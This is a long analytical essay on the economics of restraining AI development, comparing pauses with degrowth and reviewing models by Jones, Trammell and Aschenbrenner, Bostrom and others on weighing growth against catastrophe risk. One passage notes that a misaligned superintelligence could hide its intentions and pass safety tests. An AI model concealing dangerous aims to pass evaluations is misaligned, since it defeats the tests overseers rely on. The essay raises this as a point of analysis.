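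The 2.9% gap caused by the delay lasts for as long as growth continues at 5%, and the output lost over the ten years adds up to about 38% of what the economy produces in a year today. The delayed economy reaches every level of output about seven months late. This loss is substantial, but it comes from getting richer a little later, whereas degrowth would make the average person poorer than they are now.

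### Voters, rivals and the poor

People usually resist losing what they have more strongly than missing a gain. Under degrowth, many people in rich countries would fly less, drive less and earn less. A pause on more capable models would let them keep what they have, including access to the AI models they already use. Some would still lose a great deal, such as patients whose diseases a stronger model would have helped to cure. But patients rarely know which treatments they have missed, so they are less likely to vote against the delay.

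This advantage disappears if restraint extends to models already in use. Girard, Rio and Couillet (2025), in *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth*, describe "ratchet effects", by which a society comes to depend on a technology until individuals can't easily give it up. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and offices rely on would make them give up something they already use, whereas a rule against training a stronger model next year would not. The number of models people rely on in this way grows each year.

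Rivalry between countries is a serious obstacle to both degrowth and AI restraint, and in one respect it is worse for AI. Each tonne of carbon a country avoids emitting does some good even if its neighbours do nothing. But if one country stops training stronger models, a less careful rival may build a dangerous one anyway and gain a military advantage.

Restraint in AI, however, needs far fewer people to agree than degrowth does. Parrique describes degrowth as the sum of countless small changes by households, companies and governments. Only a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, train frontier models, and they depend on very few suppliers. According to Girard and colleagues, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that can etch the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC leads their production. The Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and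 Allen (2026) note in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that Samsung and SK Hynix supply about 70% of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory.

Governments that control these suppliers can limit how fast compute grows. Degrowth has no equivalent, because no single machine is needed for all consumption. But this control is incomplete, because chips already in data centres would keep working and better training methods would get more out of them. Governments would also have to check that their rivals were complying.

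The needs of the poor are a weak objection to a short pause. Poor countries can build roads, clinics and power stations without a stronger frontier model. If AI would make them richer sooner, they lose some income by waiting, and losing 3% of a small income hurts more than losing 3% of a large one. But the objection gets stronger as the delay gets longer. Under a permanent ban in the example, output would be 25% lower than with AI after ten years and 44% lower after twenty.

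How long restraint lasts is therefore crucial. A degrowing economy would also eventually stop shrinking, but it would stay small by design, whereas a pause is supposed to end, after which growth speeds up. If developers could never end the pause, the losses would be as large as under a ban.

### AI's share of current growth

The example assumes that the economy would keep growing at its old rate during a pause. That rate may be too high, because AI investment already accounts for much of US growth. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that the economy grew nearly twice as fast in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. The government had first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4%, and raised the figure partly because companies had invested more in AI and software than it had thought.

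The share of this growth attributed to AI depends on how imports are counted. When a US company buys a server from abroad, statisticians count the purchase as investment and then subtract the import, since the server adds nothing to US production. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025, a much-repeated figure that leaves out this subtraction. But he warned against concluding that growth would otherwise have been close to zero. According to Fortune (2025), he thought that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and that other sectors might have made up about half the difference.

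Soto and colleagues subtract net imports of computers and parts. Their estimates, which Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) sets out, vary widely from quarter to quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, AI contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% growth, or roughly a third. In the last quarter of 2025 it contributed only 0.14 points, because imports offset most of the 0.75 points from investment. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, finds a similar share in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (2026). His figure for the year to the second quarter of 2026 is 36% after subtracting imports, and 50% on the broadest measure before subtracting them. For the third quarter, Menzie Chinn calculates in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that AI-related investment and imports were about equal, so the direct effect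 on growth was small.

All of these economists have to guess which computers and software are for AI, because the national accounts have no separate line for it. A third is a reasonable estimate for 2026 as a whole, but it could be far off in any one quarter.

AI also supports growth through the stock market. US households' financial assets have risen from $109 trillion to $142 trillion since the release of ChatGPT, and Knightley estimates that the increase now adds spending worth about 0.44% of GDP. His estimate is probably too high, since he attributes the whole increase to enthusiasm for AI. The richest fifth of households by income own 72% of the country's wealth, while the bottom 60% own 15%. A fall in share prices would therefore hit rich households first, though workers would suffer too if those households cut their spending.

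Part of the loss would be recoverable. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) describes businesses that can't find construction workers because data centres have hired them. Investment in other buildings has fallen since the start of 2025. If AI companies built less, other businesses could eventually use some of the workers and materials they use now, though some people would be out of work in the meantime. Baker worries that the economy is vulnerable to the collapse of an AI bubble, which could happen without any policy of restraint.

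Suppose that AI investment supplies a third of the economy's 2% growth and that all of it stops for the year of the pause. Growth that year falls to about 1.3%, and output after ten years is 3.5% lower than without the pause, compared with 2.9% lower when these costs are left out. If the pause set off a recession in which output fell by 2%, output after ten years would be 6.7% lower than without the pause, but still 52% higher than today, provided that AI brought the faster growth afterwards.

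A pause in training would probably not stop all AI investment, because companies need data centres to run existing models as well as to train new ones. An abrupt or open-ended halt would do more damage, since investors have paid for capabilities they expect to arrive. The losses would also fall heavily on a few companies and shareholders. Small groups with a lot at stake often lobby more effectively than large groups whose members each have little at stake, so restraint could cost most people little and still meet fierce opposition.

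### Superintelligence as a reason for degrowth

Some degrowth scholars reject the attempt to separate the two questions. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, imagines that engineers have learned to give a superintelligence whatever goals they choose, and that it then develops in an economy where governments leave almost everything to markets. Firms grow mainly by reinvesting the earnings they keep, which are equal to:

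output − wages − payments to owners − wear and tear − taxes

Firms that keep more will outgrow the rest. Pueyo expects that successful firms, if run by a superintelligence and free of political limits, would push each of the subtracted terms towards its minimum. Wages would fall to subsistence or disappear as machines replaced workers. Payments to owners would disappear too, because a firm without human owners could reinvest everything and outgrow one that pays dividends. Firms would end up producing for one another, and growth would no longer benefit any human. Because the rich would lose too, Pueyo hopes some of them will support a change of system.

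Pueyo proposes changing what the economy rewards. Customers and governments would favour firms that pay well and use few resources, and weaker competition could slow technological change to a more manageable pace. He doubts that ordinary regulation would be enough, because globalisation limits what governments can do, rules for software are harder to write than rules for nuclear material, and people who lived off the profits of far more capable machines would be like parasites.

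The thought experiment is a good answer to anyone who assumes that a richer economy must be good for people. But the bad outcome comes from competition without political limits, and output could in principle keep growing under strict limits. Pueyo's timetable is also a problem for his proposal. He thinks the economic system has to change before a point of no return, which may come well before superintelligence, but replacing it would take decades even if most people wanted to. Anyone who accepts his warning therefore has a strong reason to slow AI in the meantime, and the reason is stronger if they think degrowth will never happen.

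O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue from post-growth economics, a family of ideas that includes degrowth. They think nobody can expect to solve the alignment problem, the task of making a model act on human intentions and values, inside an economy that is itself out of line with human wellbeing. They warn that developers would in effect be training AI to pursue endless growth. This is doubtful as a description of training, since developers teach models to predict text and complete tasks and don't reward them for raising GDP. They argue more convincingly that competition for profit rewards haste, whatever goals companies give their models.

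They also connect AI to the ecological case for degrowth. Growth of 5% a year would make the economy in the example 63% larger in ten years. Its ecological footprint would rise unless the damage done by each unit of output fell by 39%. At 2% growth, a cut of 18% would be enough. AI might help achieve such cuts, but O'Neill and colleagues expect people to use much of any efficiency gain to consume more. A government that wanted the faster growth would need a much better answer to the ecological problem than governments have now.

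Several of their proposals would work in a growing economy. They suggest limits on data centres' energy use, budgets for compute, non-profit ownership of the leading AI laboratories, and a preference for specialised tools over agents that act by themselves. A compute budget limits one input to one industry, so the rest of the economy can keep growing. A government could adopt it without accepting anything else in post-growth economics.

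### Which forms of restraint survive

Someone who rejects degrowth can most easily support pacing, because it lets both the economy and AI keep improving. They can also support a pause of a year or two if it covers only the training of more capable models and developers can meet the conditions for ending it. They can support a lasting ban on a narrow class of dangerous models too, as long as companies can provide most of AI's benefits in other ways.

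A permanent ban on all more capable general models is harder to reconcile with rejecting degrowth. It would not be degrowth, since output in the example still rises by 22% in ten years. But if AI would have brought growth of 5%, the ban would permanently deny poor people large gains, which is also an important objection to degrowth. Voters would resist the withdrawal of models that people already depend on much as they would resist degrowth. Rejecting degrowth does rule out Latouche's moratorium on innovation in general.

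Rivalry can cause any of these measures to fail, including the mildest. Someone who rejects degrowth only because countries won't act together needs a specific reason to think they would cooperate on AI, such as the small number of companies involved or the control of chips.

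## Models that weigh faster benefits against the risk of catastrophe

Whether delaying AI is worth losing 3% of output depends on whether the delay prevents a catastrophe. Economists and philosophers have built models to weigh the lost benefits against the risk, and they reach very different conclusions. In one model, a prosperous society should stop using AI for growth after a few years, or never start. Other models imply either that faster growth makes humanity more likely to survive or that people alive today should accept an enormous risk of extinction in exchange for much longer lives. These differences come almost entirely from the models' assumptions.

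### How risk adds up

Most of these models use a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is a constant h per year, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−hT). A hazard rate of 0.1% a year gives a 9.5% chance of catastrophe within a century, and a rate of 1% gives a 63% chance.

When the yearly risk of catastrophe changes over time, the chance of avoiding one depends on the sum of the yearly risks. Even a risk of 0.1% a year makes catastrophe certain eventually if it never falls, because the sum grows without limit. A risk that starts ten times higher, at 1%, but shrinks by 5% a year adds up to only 20%, which leaves an 82% chance (e^(−0.2)) that the catastrophe never happens.

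Doubling the speed of development halves the state risk of each dangerous stage, because people spend half as long in it. Faster development doesn't by itself change transition risk, which comes with each advance no matter when it happens.

### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones set out the best-known model of AI growth and extinction in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), and published it in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). A planner who acts for everyone decides how many years to run an AI that makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year. Each year also carries a 1% chance that the AI kills everybody. Once the planner turns it off, consumption stays at the level it has reached and the danger is over. After T years:

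consumption = today's consumption × e^(0.1T)

chance of survival = e^(−0.01T)

One more year brings 10% more consumption and a 1% chance of losing everything. Whether that is a good trade depends on v, the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in a year. The expected loss from another year is 1% × v and the gain is 10%, so the planner should stop when v reaches 10. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, and average consumption is $40,000, so v starts at roughly 6.

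As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises. How fast v rises depends on a number economists call γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

If c is consumption relative to today, then v equals 6 + ln(c) when γ is 1, so v reaches 10 only when people are about 55 (e⁴) times as rich as today. When γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, so v reaches 10 when people are just 57% richer.

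| γ | Years of running the AI | Final consumption (today = 1) | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 2.25 | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Jones calculates the results for 1, 2 and 3. The row for 1.5 applies his formula to a value that *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses as a central estimate from macroeconomics.

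If the AI carries a risk of 2% a year instead of 1%, the planner should stop when v reaches 5. Since v is already 6, the planner never turns the AI on, whatever the value of γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration. The model therefore can't establish how long anyone should run a real AI, but it shows that a small disagreement about the risk can change the planner's best choice from running the AI for forty years to never turning it on.

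It also shows why rich and poor people might disagree. With γ at 2 and a risk of 1% a year, someone who consumes half the US average would want to run the AI for about eleven years, while someone who consumes 60% more than the average wouldn't want to run it at all. Most of humanity consumes far less than half the US average, so a planner using US consumption figures would be more cautious than one using global figures.

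### The value of longer lives

In a second version of the model, the planner takes a single risk at the start, and AI then permanently raises annual growth from 2% to 10%. With γ close to 1, the planner should accept a risk of up to 35%. The limit falls to 4.9% when γ is 2 and to 1.9% when γ is 3.

Even unlimited wealth would barely change this. When γ is 2, wellbeing equals 7 − 1/c, so it is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Risking 6 to get 7 makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is below one in seven. People would keep getting richer at 2% a year without AI, which halves the acceptable risk to one in fourteen, or 7.1%.

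Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than higher incomes do. Jones supposes that AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With 10% growth, the acceptable risk then rises from 4.9% to 29% when γ is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% when γ is 3. Extra income adds less to people's lives as they get richer, but a second century of life may be worth as much as the first. So anyone who wants to justify taking a large risk on AI needs to argue that it will transform medicine, not just raise incomes.

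In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future makes the planner more cautious if lives don't get longer, because extinction destroys more. If lives do get longer, it raises the acceptable risk above 90%, because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed while the death rate falls, so the population grows faster forever. In another example, he fixes the number of births each year instead, and doubling life expectancy then justifies a risk of up to 50%. This still assumes that a world with twice as many people is twice as good. Someone who doesn't think a larger population is better in itself has no reason to accept either figure.

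Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He notes that many people disagree, and that their view would justify more caution.

The planner in this model can't make AI safer by waiting. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to let the planner pause. He later found an error in his code, and the corrected version shows that a pause is best for some parameter values.

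### Paying for safety

Society could also spend money on making AI safer, which Jones examined in 2025. His figures for the value of life show why a large amount could be justified. If a typical American's life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to that person, or two and a half years' consumption. Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 a year. Spending that removed only a tenth of the risk would still be worth $500 a year per person. He concluded that people are investing too little in AI safety even from a selfish point of view.

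Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, or just over one cent per person. They think the true figure is much higher, because it should include the cost of regulation and spending on preventing smaller disasters. But it would have to be thousands of times the estimate to come near $500 per person, even after adjusting for lower incomes outside the United States.

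The weak point of this calculation is its assumption about how much spending improves safety. If nobody knows how to make AI safer, even a large budget will achieve little. The argument also doesn't directly address how fast AI should be developed, since a government could pay for much more safety research without slowing AI down.

### Growth as a route to safety

When Jones's planner turns the AI off, nothing else threatens humanity. Trammell and Aschenbrenner start instead from a world that is already dangerous because of technology it already has. In their basic model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Cumulative risk is then the sum, over every level of technology, of:

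hazard at that level × time spent at that level

Suppose humanity has to pass through three stages of twenty years each before it reaches safety, with hazards of 0.1%, 0.5% and 0.2% a year. The annual hazards add up to 2% + 10% + 4% = 16%, which gives a 15% chance of catastrophe. If all technology advances twice as fast, each stage lasts ten years and the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. People might think the acceleration was a mistake, because they would enter the most dangerous stage ten years early. If technology stopped for good in that stage, a catastrophe would be certain in the long run.

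The argument works only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero. If it never does, a catastrophe will happen whatever the pace of development, and acceleration may bring it forward.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect societies to become safer once they are rich enough to pay for safety. In a fuller version of their model, a planner divides what the economy could produce between consumption and safety. New technology raises the hazard if the planner does nothing. At first people are poor, and the planner spends everything on consumption. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so the planner spends more on safety and the hazard starts to fall. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some expect pollution to follow the same path as countries get richer. In the model, the hazard falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of lasting survival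 only if γ is above 1.

When γ is above 1, people in both models care more about safety as they get richer. This supports caution about AI in Jones's model, where they get safety by turning off the source of danger, and faster technology in this model, where they get it by becoming rich enough to afford protection.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world in which the risk of catastrophe is about 0.1% a year today, γ is 1.5 and technology grows by 2% a year. In this world, humanity has a 65% chance of lasting survival. If all technology jumped ten years ahead overnight, that chance would rise by only 0.7 percentage points. A 1.1% risk of catastrophe from the jump itself would cancel the gain.

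The result also changes when the danger comes from developing the technology. If people develop it twice as fast and the yearly hazard doubles, they face twice the danger for half the time, so cumulative risk stays the same. If the yearly hazard quadruples, cumulative risk doubles. AI's yearly hazard could rise that sharply if hurried developers skipped tests, or if institutions had to absorb too many changes at once.

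A planner can offset some of this by spending more on safety when technology moves faster. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates how much this helps, because it assumes one safety measure can cover many experiments. That is true of monitoring wastewater for new viruses, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

In the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest speed of development is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Below that speed, they find, faster development brings both more consumption and less risk. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, they add that going too fast can increase the danger if the hazard rises more than proportionally with speed.

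For example, suppose that at today's speed, state risk adds 5 percentage points to cumulative risk and transition risk adds 20, and that doubling the speed would quadruple the yearly hazard from new technology. At half the speed, state risk would rise to 10 points and transition risk would fall to 10, so the total would drop from 25 to 20. If state risk were 20 points today and transition risk 5, the world would have to double its speed to get the same improvement. We can't tell from the mathematics which case better describes AI.

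Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that holding back particular technologies may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all technology. Vaccines and other protective technologies can keep improving during a pause in one technology, but not during permanent stagnation in all of them. The business newsletter 2PM therefore goes too far when it takes their paper as proof that slowing down doesn't work and that risk "is outrun".

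They also give an example in which acceleration is disastrous. If safety measures improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast dangerous technology advances, speeding up that technology can turn a survivable future into certain catastrophe. Parts of AI policy fit this example, since parliaments don't pass laws faster when models improve faster. But the example fits AI only partly, because AI could speed up safety research.

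Their most favourable results depend on governments choosing the best policy, and they cite other researchers who think actual policy falls far short of it. They also reject the conclusion that governments should leave technology alone, because growth in their model makes people safer largely by leading to strict regulation.

Critics of earlier drafts raised two further doubts. According to a *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that existential risk in the model came from consumption, when the worst dangers probably come from the growth of technology. The 2024 version answers this objection by making the hazard depend directly on technology, but it still assumes that protection becomes affordable fast enough. In an online discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter suggested that if growth stopped, the hazard would drop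 almost to zero because nobody would invent new dangers. That would be true if all the danger came from new inventions, but existing weapons would remain.

### Launching superintelligence now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. In his earlier paper "Astronomical Waste", he counted everyone who might ever live and put safety far ahead of speed. In the 2026 paper, he counts only people who already exist, about 170,000 of whom die every day.

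These people have about forty years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone with that risk for life can expect to live for about 1 ÷ 0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching gives people more expected years than never launching when:

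(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

If superintelligence would add only twenty years of life, the threshold is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the threshold rises to 1 − 40/(2 × 60), or 67%.

These thresholds compare launching now with never launching, so they don't show that launching now is the best choice. A launch with a 90% risk of extinction would fall below the 97% threshold, but waiting for a safer one could be much better.

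The 97% figure also depends on counting distant years in full. Many of Bostrom's calculations instead discount future years by 3% a year. At that rate, forty years of life expectancy is worth about 18 years today and 1,400 years is worth about 33, so the threshold drops to 44%.

Most people would also refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once. To allow for this, Bostrom uses an estimate from health economics in which each added year counts for slightly less than the one before. Someone with these preferences would accept the bet only if the chance of winning were at least 60%. But this adjustment lowers the 97% threshold only to about 93%, because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40.

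Another objection is that medicine might extend life without superintelligence. If medicine had a 10% chance of giving living people the same 1,400 years, their life expectancy without a launch would be 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 1,400 = 176 years, and the threshold would be 87%. With a 50% chance, the threshold would be 49%.

Bostrom considers this possibility by calculating what happens if mortality falls to the same low level before the launch. He finds that people should then wait longer. The extra wait is modest if they discount the future by 3% a year and larger if they discount it by 1.5%. He considers such a breakthrough more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away. Anyone who expects specialised AI to achieve it soon has much less reason to hurry the launch.

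### How long to wait

The simplest model of waiting, which Bostrom credits to Binder (2021), weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the danger of living without it. In this model, p is the chance that a launch today would be catastrophic, r is the yearly rate at which safety work shrinks that risk, and m is the chance per year of dying before the launch. Because r applies continuously to the remaining risk, the risk after t years is p × e^(−rt). With r at 10%, the risk falls by 9.5% in a year, and with r at 50%, it falls by 39%. To keep the formula simple, we assume that life after a successful launch is so long that the years before it hardly count.

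At any moment, waiting lowers the launch risk at a rate of r × p a year. It also exposes people to a chance m per year of dying first, which matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so the cost is m × (1 − p) a year. People should wait as long as the gain is larger than the cost, and launch when the two are equal:

p = m/(m + r)

Bostrom sets m at 2.5% a year for living people. For humanity's survival, m is the chance of extinction from other causes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner put today's hazard at about 0.1% a year, following an often-cited figure. The table uses both values and an initial launch risk of 50%.

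| Rate at which the risk shrinks, per year (r) | Best wait for living people | Launch risk by then | Best wait for human survival | Launch risk by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% | 170 years | 9% |
| 10% | 9 years | 20% | 39 years | 1% |
| 50% | 5 years | 5% | 11 years | 0.2% |

The best wait for people alive today is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate (r). If r is only 1%, most of them would die before waiting made AI much safer, while at 50% a short wait provides most of the safety benefit.

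Bostrom's own formula also counts the years people live before the launch, but this makes little difference. With r at 10%, the wait is 9.5 years. Discounting the future by 3% a year lengthens the wait to 11.6 years, because people then care more about surviving the near future. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years.

The figure of 2.5% a year overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It implies that 200 million of the eight billion people alive today would die in the first year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only 62 million a year, or about 0.8%. Most people alive today are young enough that their deaths are decades away. With m at 0.8% and r at 10%, the best wait is about 19 years instead of 9. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so 19 years is somewhat too long, and the best wait is between the two.

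The best launch date also differs from person to person. With r at 10%, someone with ten years left should want an immediate launch, even at a 50% risk, while someone with sixty years left should prefer to wait twelve years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, favours an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose. He admits that someone who thinks a person has had a full life by about seventy would reach the opposite conclusion, but he rejects that view because superintelligence could restore the health that makes later years worth living.

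Under Binder's rule, sharing safety methods could also backfire. If r is 10%, a government that puts its chance of being destroyed in a war at 1% a year should launch once p, the risk from launching, falls to 9%. If another country gives that government a method that cuts the risk from 12% to 8%, the government has reason to launch at once, although humanity would be more likely to survive if it waited until the risk was 1%.

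All of these dates depend on r, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) instead treats the productivity of safety work as uncertain, and *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models what society can learn about a technology by scaling it up slowly.

### People the calculation leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of making a reckless policy look reasonable by leaving out everyone who hasn't been born. Bostrom openly says that he leaves them out, and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström replies that a thinker is responsible for which calculation he publishes first, especially if a superintelligence may arrive before he finishes the one that includes future people.

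The table shows that the omission matters a great deal. With r at 10%, the model justifies waiting 9 years if only living people count, and 39 years if the aim is humanity's survival. The reader has to choose between these aims before using the model to get a date.

Living people may also care about those who come later. Bostrom considers only living people's concern for one another, which he thinks roughly cancels out because grandparents would accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and grandchildren an earlier one for their grandparents'. But people who want humanity to continue after their deaths have a reason to wait that no opposing concern offsets. Häggström suspects that most people would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% risk of human extinction. This is plausible, but he offers no survey to support it.

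The surgery comparison is also weak on consent. A patient decides whether to have an operation, but a company that launches superintelligence decides for everybody, including people who would have refused. Häggström accepts that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, and instead asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. This wouldn't protect the minority, but it would stop a few executives from taking the risk on everyone's behalf.

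### Moving fast and then pausing

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom divides the time before a launch into phases. In Phase 1, superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so researchers can study only weaker models and progress is moderate. Phase 2 begins when they have a system that could be launched. For the first weeks or months they learn very quickly, because they can examine the real system and use it to help with the research. Progress stays fast for about another year, slows to the Phase 1 rate for several years, and finally almost stops.

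With these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years at the start of Phase 2. Hurrying through Phase 1 can even be worthwhile, because the period of fast learning then starts sooner. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, superintelligence would normally be ready in five years, but for some levels of risk the best launch date is only 1.3 years away.

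The advice depends on the assumption that researchers learn quickly in Phase 2. If they learned at the same rate before and after superintelligence existed, a pause at the end would have no special value. Hurrying would also be a mistake if methods for examining a superintelligent system took years to develop, because they would not be ready when it arrived.

Bostrom also adds safety tests to the model. At the start of Phase 2, seven levels of risk from 1% to 99% are equally likely, so the average risk is 50%. The chance that the system fails a test equals its true risk. Passing one test lowers the estimated risk to about 20%, while failing it raises the estimate to about 80%. The developer should therefore launch early after good results and keep working after bad ones, instead of choosing a launch date in advance.

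A single pass shifts the estimate this far because the model assumes that dangerous systems usually fail the test. But Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence could hide its intentions. If a dangerous system passed as often as a safe one, a pass would provide no information, and a developer who relied on it could launch with the risk still at 50%.

People who hurried through Phase 1 expecting a pause would be worse off if competition then prevented it. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead to take extra care, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that the leaders are only months ahead, so such a pause would be short. A government-imposed pause could last longer, but he worries that it might become permanent or push the work into the military or to less careful countries.

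### What a year of delay has to achieve

Under the rule for waiting, a year of delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the launch risk by more than m × (1 − p). At a launch risk of 20%, the required reduction is about 0.1 percentage points for someone who cares only about humanity's survival (m = 0.1%). For someone who cares only about the lives of people alive today, it is about 0.6 points if m is the current death rate, or 2 points if m is Bostrom's figure of 2.5%.

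If the launch risk is 20%, removing 0.6 points in a year means cutting it by about 3%, which seems modest for a whole field of research. If the risk is only 1%, researchers would have to remove more than three quarters of it to justify another year's delay. People who think superintelligence would be very dangerous can therefore favour waiting even if they expect slow progress on safety, but going ahead can be reasonable for those who put the risk at about 1%.

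This supports the case for restraint made by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would hold AI back considerably as it became more powerful, even though living people would get its benefits later. He also asks opponents of restraint to consider the cases in which humanity would survive only by slowing down. If they accept that such cases are realistic but refuse to prepare for them, he argues, their plan for those cases is "to die".

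But Carlsmith also thinks that restraint could make things worse, for example by concentrating power in a few hands or letting authoritarian governments take the lead. If a delay meant that a less careful developer launched first, waiting would increase the risk and would not be justified even if the death rate were very low.

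## How speed and capability trade off against understanding

How long a delay is worth accepting depends on how fast safety work reduces the risk, a rate that nobody has measured. That rate depends on how researchers learn about AI systems. Slowing down gives them more time to learn if they learn mainly by studying existing models, but it also slows their learning if that comes mainly from building stronger ones.

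### A race, a budget or a dependence

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". He expected researchers to have a reliable way of scanning a model for faults, such as a tendency to deceive, between 2030 and 2035. But he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, the scanning method would arrive three to nine years after the AI. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability. A delay that short would not close the gap unless the research also sped up, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

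Work on capability and work on understanding draw on the same people and chips, which the picture of a race between them leaves out. Compute used for one is unavailable to the other. Suppose a company uses 95 units of compute to make its models more capable and 5 to understand them. Moving ten units to understanding would triple the compute for that work and cut the compute for capability by about a tenth. While understanding's share is this small, increasing it slows capability work only slightly.

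Researchers need ideas as well as compute, so tripling their compute would not triple what they learn. Amodei notes that outsiders can study many questions in interpretability without huge amounts of compute. Work on understanding models can also earn money. Mortgage lenders, for example, can't use a model that nobody can explain, because the law requires them to explain their decisions. Governments can also add funding. FAS's *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that the US government fund interpretability research and favour interpretable models when it buys AI.

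Understanding may also depend on capability. Nobody could study how AI agents coordinate with one another until agents could carry out long tasks. If most of the important questions are like this, developers have to build stronger models before they can answer them. This is why Bostrom would hurry at first and pause at the end.

People who think understanding is racing to keep up with capability will want to slow capability down or speed research up. Those who think the two compete for the same resources will want to reallocate them. Those who think understanding depends on having capable models to study will want to continue until models become informative, then slow down. Each view can be true of different questions. Weighing them requires a theoretical model in which people can learn both from larger AI systems and from having more time.

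### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

*Technology Speed Limits*, by the MIT economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, provides such a model. In it, learning by doing means finding out about a technology by scaling it up, through further development or wider use. Learning by waiting means finding out by letting time pass at a fixed scale. Both are needed to discover some facts, such as a side effect that appears only at a large scale and after several years.

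In the model, a technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. The further it scales, the more society gains if it is good or loses if it is bad. A company decides in each period how far to scale it, and can never scale it back. Learning by doing is therefore risky, because the company may discover harm it can no longer undo, while learning by waiting postpones the benefits.

A two-year example with invented numbers shows why irreversibility makes delay valuable. At full scale, a technology brings society a gain of 1 a year if it is good and a loss of 3 a year if it is bad. The chance that it is bad is 20%, so the average gain is:

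0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 a year

Launching at full scale immediately is worth 0.4 over two years. Suppose instead that a year of waiting would reveal for certain whether the technology is bad. Society would gain nothing in the first year. In the second, it would launch only if the technology was good, for an average gain of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Waiting gives up an average gain of 0.2 in the first year and avoids an average loss of 0.6 in the second. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

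If society could withdraw the technology, it would have no reason to wait. It could launch at once, gain 0.2 on average in the first year and stop if the technology turned out to be bad. That plan is worth 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0.

Waiting is less attractive when people learn only by doing. Let x be the scale in the first year, from 0 to 1, and suppose that the chance of discovering the harm is also x. If people discover it, they are stuck at scale x in the second year. If they don't, they expand to full scale. The value over two years is:

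0.2x + 0.8 − 0.2 × [x × 3x + (1 − x) × 3] = 0.2 + 0.8x − 0.6x²

This is highest when x, the first-year scale, is two thirds. A smaller launch would provide too little information, and a larger one would lock in too much harm. If there is also a separate 50% chance that the harm will come to light simply with time, the best first-year scale falls to one third.

| What can expose the harm in the first year | Best scale in the first year | Average value over two years |
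|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Full | 0.40 |
| Scale only | Two thirds | 0.47 |
| Scale, plus a 50% chance from time | One third | 0.53 |
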